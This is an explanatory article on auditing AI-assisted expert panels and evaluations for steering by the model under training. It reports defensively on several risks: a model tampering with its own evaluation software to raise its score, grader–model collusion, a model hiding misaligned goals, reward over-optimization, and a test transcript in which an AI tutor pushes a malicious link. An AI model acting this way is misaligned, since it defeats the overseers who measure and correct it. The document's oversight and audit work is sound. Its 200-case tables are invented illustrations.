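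The draw has to be unpredictable as well as balanced. Wang and Baiocchi mention that clinical trials may assign help by whether a patient's record number is odd or even. That would be unsafe here because the model might see the number in the file it reads, and training could then teach it to answer differently in the two groups.

Logging the unseen briefs means that the model and the assistant do the same work in every case, so nothing in their task reveals the draw. It also lets the developer compare similar cases. Suppose the brief favours the trained model in 1,200 of the 2,000 cases and the rival in 800. The developer can check how often the panel sides with the model in each set, with and without the brief. If briefs that favour the model move verdicts by 15 points but those that favour the rival hardly move them, the specialists are following the assistant selectively, and the developer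 should look at how the two kinds of brief present their evidence.

Even if the list is sealed, a specialist who opens one of these cases will see that it has no brief. Someone who normally has help may treat the case as a test and work harder on it, or feel lost and guess. The developer can record the time spent on each case and use the outsiders' votes as a check, because outsiders normally work without a brief.

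## Comparing assisted verdicts with unassisted ones

Random withholding shows how much an assistant changes a panel's verdicts on average, but not which verdicts it changes, because each case gets only one. In a paired audit, one panel judges a case with the assistant's brief and another judges the same case without it. The developer then examines the cases where the two panels disagree.

### Running a paired audit

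In the medical example, the audit could work like this.

1. Draw cases at random from the next round and mix in 200 settled cases that look no different.
2. Have the nine regular specialists judge them with briefs, as they normally would. A second panel of nine, who have never read a brief and so carry nothing over from earlier ones, judges the same cases without any AI.
3. Don't tell either panel how the other voted or which cases are settled.
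4. Ask the assistant for its own verdict on each case and keep it on file, even if the briefs don't state one.
5. Send every disagreement on an unsettled case to a slower review, along with a random sample of the agreements, since both panels can make the same mistake. Three senior specialists read the complete record without AI and without a time limit, and choose an answer before they learn how anyone voted.
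6. Sort the disagreements by which panel was right and by whether the assisted verdict favoured the trained model.

Auditing only the cases where the assistant has low confidence takes less work but can miss its confident mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to detect deceptive behaviour in transcripts of AI assistants. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so an audit of only its low-confidence answers would have missed many of the mistakes that mattered most.

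The two panels also have to be the same size, because a majority of nine is usually right more often than a majority of three. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe nearly making this mistake. On one dataset, old ratings had slipped into their unassisted group, giving it about seven answers per question while the assisted groups had about three. The extra votes made unassisted raters look stronger and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software silently dropped 25.8% of the unassisted answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It dropped only 0.08% in an assisted group whose screen constrained the format, and this difference accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage. Shi and colleagues corrected both errors, but a developer who checks only the final percentages would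 not notice errors like these.

### What a disagreement can mean

A disagreement between the assisted and unassisted panels is an improvement when, for example, the unassisted panel prefers a drug that the patient's kidneys can't clear, and the assisted panel rejects it because the brief mentioned a kidney value on page 40 of the record. It is steering when the assisted panel prefers the trained model's drug because the brief left out the trial that found it ineffective. It is noise when both panels split five to four and either could easily have gone the other way on another day.

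All three look the same in a spreadsheet of verdicts. To find out how much noise to expect, the developer can have two unassisted panels judge the same cases. If they disagree on 24 of 200 settled cases, the second panel will be wrong and the first right in about 12 of them. So if an assisted panel gets about 12 cases wrong that an unassisted panel got right, that doesn't show that the briefs did any harm.

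Closer agreement among assisted judges doesn't show that the briefs improved their verdicts, either. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have informed the four readers or anchored them to similar scores. Telling which happened requires knowing what the paper deserved, and a medical audit likewise requires a standard from outside both panels, which settled cases provide.

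### Two hundred settled cases

The invented results below match the panel's usual accuracy of 82% with briefs and 70% without.

| | Unassisted panel right | Unassisted panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assisted panel right** | 126 | 38 |
| **Assisted panel wrong** | 14 | 22 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 148 cases where both panels were right or both wrong. If briefs made no difference to accuracy, the other 52 should split about evenly. The test statistic is

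$$\frac{(38-14)^2}{38+14} \approx 11.1,$$

and a value this high would come up by chance less than once in a thousand audits. The assistant clearly helps overall.

However, in 12 of the 14 harmed cases, the assisted panel wrongly preferred the trained model's answer. If harm were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.013.

That calculation assumes that the trained model had the better answer in half the cases. If it had the worse answer in 70% of them, the panel would have more opportunities to err in its favour. About 10 of the 14 harmed cases should then favour it by chance, and 12 or more would do so 16% of the time. The developer can avoid the assumption by comparing error rates. Suppose the unassisted panel was right in 70 cases where the trained model had the worse answer and in 70 where it had the better one. The assisted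 panel then went wrong in 17% of the cases where the model's answer was worse and 3% of those where it was better.

The next table shows how a gain in accuracy can hide this. It assumes that the trained model had the better answer in 100 of the 200 cases and that the other errors fall evenly.

| Errors | In the trained model's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted panel only | 19 | 19 |
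| Both panels | 11 | 11 |
| Assisted panel only | 12 | 2 |

Without briefs, the panel makes 60 errors, 30 in each direction. With briefs, it makes 36, of which 23 favour the trained model and 13 go against it. Judged only by accuracy, which rises from 70% to 82%, the assistant should stay, and that may well be the right decision. But training on the assisted verdicts will reinforce whatever the 12 wrongly approved answers have in common. If the rate holds, a round of 2,000 verdicts will include about 120 such approvals. The developer should therefore read the 12 briefs and look for a shared fault to correct, such as nine of them leaving out a contrary trial.

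The audit can't be much smaller than this. A sample of 50 settled cases would probably include three or four harmed cases. Even if there were four and all favoured the trained model, a split this uneven would have a 0.125 probability of occurring by chance.

### Ten ways of showing the same fact-check

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows that results depend heavily on what the judges see. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, one of the researchers, warns that an experiment may show that assistance raises accuracy overall, while a breakdown of the results shows that raters do worse than they would alone whenever the AI is wrong.

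The assistant in the study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the assistant's confidence. The assistant beat individual raters overall (87.7% to 75.1%), but people did better on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

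Jain and colleagues then recruited ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each, to judge the low-confidence sentences. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's search results, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The tenth saw a debate, which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table gives results for six groups on the 280 sentences.

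| What raters saw | Right overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| Everything | No significant change | 84% | Significantly worse |
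| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The researchers define under-reliance as a rater giving the wrong verdict when the assistant had the right one, and over-reliance as raters doing worse with the assistant than without it on sentences the assistant got wrong. All the groups showed some under-reliance. Raters who saw everything except the confidence score showed the least under-reliance but the most over-reliance. The benefit of the first and the harm of the second nearly cancelled out, so the overall figure of 69.8% looks like a small, harmless gain, even though these raters were right far less often where the assistant was wrong.

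Only search results shown together with evidence helped raters where the AI was right without harming them where it was wrong. A verdict alone didn't produce significant over-reliance, but a verdict with a confidence score did, even without any reasoning. For the medical panel, this favours briefs that quote the record and the trials and leave the conclusion to the specialists. Such briefs can still sway the specialists through the choice of quotations. The fact-checking assistant had no incentive to slant that choice, because nobody was training it on the raters' verdicts.

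Debate made no significant difference, perhaps because raters ignored it. The debates contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides.

The researchers also tried accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and using the raters' majority vote elsewhere. This was right 89.3% of the time with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, which beat the AI alone. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Their measure of over-reliance is also crude. It sorts sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can come with accurate quotations that help a careful reader.

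### When the benefit disappears

In a later wave, the raters had more practice and, without help, judged the same 280 sentences correctly 74.1% of the time. Showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy, and raters who saw everything did worse, at 70.0%. Showing everything had done no overall harm earlier, with the same assistant and sentences. Some of the later raters had used the assistant before, so practice may not be the only reason for the change.

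In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. With this bonus, unassisted raters did better on sentences that the AI had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus). But raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still over-relied on them, and the gain from evidence alone was no longer significant. A medical developer should therefore repeat the audit whenever the assistant, the display or the specialists' experience changes.

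### The same pattern on other tasks

Xu and colleagues examined whether people and AI complement each other beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, long texts, factual research and deception. GPT-5-mini was nearly always right on one source. On the other eight, it scored 68.9% and a majority vote of lay raters scored 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Routing each question to whichever seemed more reliable gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

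Xu and colleagues tested assistance on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. When raters saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and 5.3 points on the others, where it was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and raters did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But they did no worse on those questions than unassisted raters, so there was no over-reliance by the stricter definition in the fact-checking study. The AI failed to help raters where it was wrong, which is a smaller problem than misleading them.

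Another method, in which GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to a person, did more damage. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the verdict would have been wrong even if every subtask had been answered perfectly. All the deception questions in this small test came out wrong. A medical brief could similarly discuss dosage at length without addressing whether the patient needs the drug, so reviewers should check what a brief leaves out as well as whether its statements are true.

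Shi and colleagues ran a larger follow-up, with 3,957 questions and 416 raters, and tested two kinds of assistance. One showed up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, and the other divided the task into subtasks, many of which Gemini had already filled in. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But where Sonnet was wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its candidate answers. Where Gemini was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks.

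When deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, assisted raters also missed more of the detailed unsafe plans. Unassisted raters recognised 89.7% of them, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for raters with the two kinds of help. Assisted raters were more accurate on safe plans, so assistance had made them more willing to approve. In training, that would reward a model for proposing unsafe plans.

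Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the groups in separate studies, and their records don't show that raters were assigned to groups at random. On some factual questions, the assistants couldn't search the web while the comparison models could, which probably made the assistance look worse. Jain led all three projects, so they are not entirely independent.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) examined people who had to identify which law a piece of online content broke. It compared conventional explanations of an AI's recommendation with "evaluative" assistance, which is meant to help people weigh the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people with evaluative assistance chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people with conventional explanations. This fits the fact-checking result that evidence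 without a verdict is safer. However, the people in these studies were not medical specialists, who might rely on an assistant more or less than crowd workers do.

### Experts who judge only at the end

The idea of using a better-informed group to check assisted judgments goes back to sandwiching, a research design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and only at the end do the experts judge whether the participants succeeded. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

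Bowman and colleagues ran the first simple version of this design in 2022, with a chat assistant helping people answer exam and reading questions. They relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. They also excluded one participant per task who did much better than the others unaided. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% and the others 57%, so the model's ability no longer fell between that participant's and the experts'.

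Sandwiching is hard to apply to an expert panel because there is no more expert group to check its verdicts. The medical audit uses settled cases instead, much as Bowman and colleagues used answer keys. A developer can also run the audit with junior doctors as the panel and have specialists judge the results. If the audit detects slanted briefs that the specialists recognize as slanted but the junior doctors don't, there is some reason to trust it when the specialists are the panel and nobody can check it directly.

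Planting errors is another way to test the audit. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on their own, then rated them again after seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had secretly made too high or too low. The first ratings, averaged after dropping the highest and lowest for each item, served as a standard that the AI had not influenced. A medical developer could plant omissions in 20 briefs, as in the test of approvers, and count how many of them the audit finds.

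### Choices that no test can settle

Settled cases can't show whether a patient should prefer more months of life or fewer weeks in hospital. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no good way to collect right answers on some subjects, such as moral questions. They also argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Their argument supports letting people decide, but it doesn't establish which answer counts when the same person answers differently depending on the brief.

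One case that Shi and colleagues describe has this problem. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters chose between two nearly identical replies. One ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a film the user had watched. The user had preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. All six assisted raters, three with each kind of help, preferred the other one. Both assistants had said that the mention of a film seemed out of place, which was reasonable because neither they nor the raters had seen the earlier conversation. By the study's standard, the assistants misled the raters, but it is at least as plausible that they helped the raters reach a sensible judgment on incomplete information.

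When a question has no settled answer, longer deliberation by specialists is the most obvious substitute, but they may still stand by their first choice, with or without the assistant. Those who use the assistant while they deliberate are also exposed to its framing for longer. If specialists work without it and have never read its briefs, the trained model has no influence on the standard, but their shared habits still do.

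A developer could instead have three assistants from different companies each write a brief, and accept only verdicts that stay the same whichever brief the specialists read. This helps expose verdicts that depend on one assistant's framing, but a verdict that passes may still be wrong, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. For example, if clinical trials mostly report survival, all three assistants may have learned to present the choice in months of life. Some of them may also have learned from text written by the trained model or related models, in which case the trained model would still have some influence on its own evaluation.

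Another possibility is to ask again later, perhaps six months after the decision, when the effect of a persuasive brief may have worn off and people know how the treatment went. But they know this only for the treatment the patient received, and patients who have died can't say whether they would choose it again. Specialists who have kept reading briefs may also confirm their earlier verdict because of the same influence, so it would be better to ask specialists who have left the panel or were never on it.

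Of these, deliberation by people who have never used the assistant is the least circular. For a choice between treatments, those people should include patients. But patients also respond to framing, so somebody should ask them the question in both framings before they read any brief.

Even without choosing a standard for value questions, a developer can check whether the assistant's framing favors the trained model's answers. Suppose one panel reads 150 cases involving such questions with the options described in months of survival, another reads them with the options described in days at home, and the verdicts differ in 60. The developer then checks how the assistant framed those 60 cases in its real briefs. If its framing were unrelated to the trained model's answer, it would favor that answer in about 30 of them. If it did so in 48, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

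A difference between the two verdicts wouldn't prove steering, since the assistant may have had good reasons. For example, a patient might have told her doctor that she wanted to live to see her daughter's wedding. But the comparison shows which verdicts depend on the brief, and the developer can leave those out of training or count them as ties.

### Whether unassisted judges are too weak

Critics could object that it makes little sense to check the assisted panel's verdicts against worse ones, since the panel has an assistant because it often fails without one. The table of 200 cases partly supports this objection. The panels disagree in 52 cases, and the unassisted panel is wrong in 38 of these, or 73%, so a developer who treated every disagreement as a fault in the brief would usually be mistaken. The comparison also misses 22 of the assisted panel's 36 errors, because the unassisted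 panel makes them too. Both problems get worse as the assistant improves and the cases get harder.

The audit uses the unassisted verdict only to find cases worth examining, and the settled answer or the slower review determines who was right. How often the unassisted judges are wrong therefore matters less than whether they are wrong about the same things as the AI. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted panels were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. On seven of the eight datasets, the panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall. A less accurate judge can therefore be the more useful check, at least when the gap in accuracy is small. In the study by Xu and colleagues, where the gap was 19 points, people could correct the AI on fewer questions.

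On settled cases, the developer can tell without unassisted judges that the assisted panel's errors lean 23 to 13 towards the trained model. The unassisted verdicts help show which of those errors came from the brief and which the specialists would have made anyway. The developer can also strengthen the unassisted judges without AI by giving them more time or practice.

These replies fail where unassisted specialists do no better than chance and no settled cases resemble the ones in question. A disagreement there doesn't show who is right, and the slower review can't help if the senior specialists are guessing too. The developer can find the level of difficulty at which this begins by grouping the settled cases by difficulty and checking how often the unassisted panel is right in each group. If the panel is right 85% of the time on routine cases and 52% on the hardest, an audit of the hardest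 cases can show that the briefs change verdicts, but not whether they improve them.

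## Combining the designs and checking a claim of independence

An audit can reveal that briefs are steering a panel but doesn't stop them, so the developer also needs safeguards that limit steering and rules for what to do when an audit finds it.

### One plan for the specialist panel

For the medical panel, a developer could combine most of the designs as follows.

1. Choose an assistant from another company's open-weight models by how little its misses overlap with the specialists', then fix its weights, prompt and sources.
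2. Have it write briefs that quote the patient's record and the trials but give no conclusion.
3. Before anyone votes, have an approver from outside the panel rate 500 of the briefs by how much they will help. The approver never learns the verdicts.
4. Have the nine specialists judge 2,000 cases, 1,800 with briefs and 200, drawn at random, without.
5. Have a second panel of nine judge the same 200 cases with briefs, and three outsiders who have never read a brief judge them without.
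6. Where the two panels disagree and the case isn't settled, ask three senior specialists to decide without AI or a time limit. Give them a sample of the agreements too.

The assistant is frozen, so the approver's ratings aren't used to train any model during the round. The developer saves the ratings to train the next assistant, which then doesn't have to learn from the panel's verdicts. If the trained model takes a step before it answers, such as choosing which tests to order, the approver's rating should be the only reward for that step.

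In the paired audit described earlier, the unassisted verdicts came from specialists who had never read a brief. Here, the withheld cases already supply unassisted verdicts, so the developer pays only for the assisted half. This is cheaper, but the comparison is less clean because the regular specialists may carry over habits from earlier briefs. The three outsiders help to detect those habits.

| Work in one round | Votes or ratings |
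|---|---|
| Nine specialists on 2,000 cases (the usual work) | 18,000 |
| Second panel on the 200 withheld cases | 1,800 |
| Three outsiders on the same cases | 600 |
| Three senior specialists on about 52 disagreements and 48 agreements | Up to 300 |
| Approver on 500 briefs | 500 |

The safeguards add up to 3,200 votes and ratings, or about 18%, although a slow review takes far longer than an ordinary vote. The estimate of 52 disagreements comes from the invented audit of 200 cases.

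The panel is also less accurate without briefs. It gets 140 of the 200 withheld cases right instead of 164, so a round produces 1,616 correct verdicts instead of 1,640. The developer can recover those 24 by training on the second panel's verdicts in the withheld cases and using the unassisted verdicts only for measurement.

These figures hold only if the new briefs are as useful as the old ones. A brief without a conclusion might help less, though the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues gives no reason to expect this. The developer should measure the 82% again before relying on it.

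### Which channels each design closes

The table compares each design with a panel that reads briefs the trained model wrote. "Records" means the trained model's access to the software that stores and scores the verdicts.

| Design | Shared weights | Persuasive answers | Common ancestry | Judges changed by exposure | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the trained model | Removed within a round | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
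| Separately trained, frozen assistant | Removed | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched |
| Opposing debater | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced only if trained separately | Untouched | Untouched |
| Approval before outcomes | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| Reward only for withheld cases | Removed | Untouched | Removed | Untouched | Untouched |
| Paired audit | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

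The audit row shows poor results because an audit changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Approval reduces tampering with the records only in the steps before the answer, because training doesn't reward those steps for a favourable vote.

Some designs work better together. Withholding supplies verdicts for the audit, and the audit shows whether a shift that withholding detects is an improvement or steering. Approval ratings make refreshes safer, because a new assistant trained on them isn't affected by the old one's influence on the panel's verdicts.

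Other combinations conflict. Frequent refreshes undo freezing and also make shifts harder to measure. At a 10% withholding rate, the developer needs to pool about three comparable rounds to detect a shift of 6 percentage points, which is impossible if the assistant is refreshed every round. Debate also conflicts with freezing, since Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than none. The plan therefore leaves out the opponent, though a developer who finds that persuasive wrong answers are the main problem might reasonably include one.

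Audits can also spoil approval if approvers learn from them which briefs won. To prevent this, the developer can tell approvers which briefs left out evidence without telling them how anyone voted.

Almost none of the designs protect the records. The developer needs ordinary security to stop the trained model and the assistant from changing the vote log, the random draw or the scoring program. A person should also recount some of the results from the original votes.

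### When to pause training and when to replace the assistant

A developer who decides what counts as a bad result after seeing it will be tempted to explain it away. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) set a rule in advance. They used AI graders to train two smaller models, one to write stories and one to plan research. In one set of experiments, a stronger model standing in for a human expert scored 100 outputs every 50 training steps. If the scores had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, they stopped training and updated the grader's prompt.

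Models began to over-optimize within a few hundred steps, and the damage was hard to reverse. Later updates to the prompt helped little, but fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full written assessments worked much better. Graders trained only on the expert's scores were easier to exploit, so the senior specialists should write down their reasons as well as their choices. With prompt updates, Ye and Benton spent most of their expert assessments on checking for over-optimization and choosing between graders, so a developer should plan for this checking from the start. Their rule has not been tested with human experts.

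For the medical panel, the rules could look like this.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Briefs turn right verdicts into wrong ones significantly more often in the trained model's favour than against it | Pause training and read those briefs |
| The panel approves the trained model more often, but the model's accuracy on settled cases falls by more than the margin of error | Pause training and go back to the last checkpoint before the fall |
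| Over three rounds, briefs add less than 6 points to the panel's accuracy | Replace the assistant |
| The regular specialists lean further towards the trained model than the outsiders do, and the gap has grown since the first round | Replace some specialists with people who haven't read briefs |

In the invented audit, 12 harmed cases favoured the trained model and 2 went against it. A split that uneven would arise by chance in about 1% of audits, so it would trigger a pause. The assistant may still be worth keeping, since its briefs raise accuracy overall. If most of the briefs in those 12 cases left out a contrary trial, instructing the assistant to include such trials might be enough. But that changes the assistant, so it counts as a refresh and needs its own test on fresh settled cases.

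A developer who tests at the usual 5% level will pause about one in twenty of the rounds in which nothing is wrong. That rate is tolerable for a medical model, but a developer who finds it too high should choose a stricter level beforehand instead of ignoring alarms later.

The 6-point threshold is half the original gain. Over three rounds, the margin of error on that gain is about 4 points, so the developer can distinguish an assistant that has fallen behind from one that scored poorly for a single month.

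The people training the model shouldn't make these decisions, because they have deadlines to meet. The head of the audit could have the power to pause training without anyone else's approval, but restarting it would also require the agreement of someone outside the company. The training team could suggest a new assistant but not choose it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the software that tested it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model released that February, reports that the company used the model extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use such work to influence the software that measures it. The company also warned that teams may accept code changes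 they don't fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight.

These evaluations informed a decision about release and safeguards, unlike the medical panel's, which supplied rewards for training. But the model's output still affected the standard that people applied to it. This happened through the software, the channel that most of the designs leave open.

Anthropic argued that the risk wasn't significant, because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. That lack of evidence is weaker support if the software the model helped repair included the tests for those goals.

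Both reasons also concern what the model might be trying to do, but a model with no hidden aim can still repair a test in a way that raises its own score, for example by counting a program that never finishes as a pass. An engineer with a deadline is less likely to question a repair that makes the results look better. A developer can check for this by keeping a set of outputs that people have already scored correctly and running them through the software before and after each repair.

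Code review offers some protection. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model states that people review most of the important code used directly in model development and infrastructure before it enters shared codebases, but only some research code. Most employees who use Claude Code let it change code without approving each change.

### Who graded Opus 4.6

Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers in both training and evaluation. AI judges supplied some of the rewards on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models ran or scored parts of the alignment audit, which looked for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Using older models prevents Opus 4.6 from grading itself, but the models are still related. Early in its training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, and Li and colleagues found that judges can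 favour models that learned from their text.

The company considered collusion between the graders and Opus 4.6 unlikely, and offered three kinds of evidence.

- Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses, but read only a handful of transcripts from one test of covert sabotage.
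- In small tests, a Claude model acting as a monitor had an opportunity to overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Nothing concerning happened, though Opus 4.5 did most of the grading.
- When told that they were grading their own work, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively no self-preference, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount.

The manual reading is the strongest evidence because part of the sample was independent of the graders. The self-preference test is less informative because a model told that the work is its own might compensate for that, and because the test doesn't measure whether the grader and the model miss the same mistakes.

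METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. METR expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

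METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgments. It also suggested setting aside some assessment methods that nobody may use to improve the model. Both recommendations match the plan for the medical panel, where a separate assistant reduces shared mistakes and settled cases stay out of training.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. That understates the manual reading and the tests by outside organisations, but he is right that people checked only a fraction of what the models graded. He quotes Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.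 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also quoted there, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected that evaluations were becoming less rigorous as models approached the thresholds that matter most.

Anthropic set out in advance some circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions about later models. One is a critical safety or security research function in which models do nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough to spot serious problems. That would also be a sensible stopping rule for evaluation software. Readers of the system cards for later models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, need an explicit statement of who debugged the tests, because a card that doesn't mention the practice is no evidence that it has stopped.

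### When models rate their own share of research

The same question arises when a developer uses its models to measure how much they contribute to research. In a hypothetical example, a company has its own model judge who led each piece of its research. By these ratings, models led 1% of the work in one month and 25% six months later.

The low first figure limits how often the rater could have wrongly credited models with leading work that people led. If it had done so for 5% of that work, the figure would have been about 5% or higher. Such errors therefore can't explain the rise to 25% unless the rater or the kind of work changed in between. A newer rater might credit models more readily, or it might have more trouble telling who led when people and models work closely together. The company could test this by having employees rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings,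 and by having the same model rate the work from both months.

The obvious alternatives, public benchmarks and staff surveys, also have problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar staff surveys. Employees' answers can be inaccurate even though employees are independent of the model's weights.

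Some measures need no rater. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. An accountant can calculate that share without asking a model who led a project, although it is weaker evidence of who made the decisions. Outsiders would still need access to the accounts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

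### Questions to ask a developer

A claim that an evaluation is independent can mean anything from a different prompt to a different company's model. A reviewer can find out which by asking the following questions.

1. Whose weights produced the briefs, grades and summaries, and when did those weights last change? The answer should name a version of each model, including any that supplied training rewards.
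2. What ancestry do the assistant and the trained model have in common? The reviewer needs to know their base models, and whether either learned from the other's text or from the same third model's.
3. Who wrote the graders, their prompts and the scoring software? If the trained model wrote or repaired any of it, ask for a list of those changes and for a person who can explain each one.
4. What share of the verdicts did people reach without AI, and how did the developer choose those cases? A count of hours spent reading transcripts doesn't answer this, and neither does a sample that a model selected.
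5. What did the audits find? Ask how many errors favoured the trained model and how many went against it, as well as for the overall accuracy.
6. Which results would have paused training, when did the developer write them down, and has one ever occurred? A developer that has run many audits without a single alarm may have set the thresholds too high.
7. What can the reviewer publish? Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions, but it could also veto publication of the review. It didn't use the veto, and METR disclosed the arrangement and hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future.
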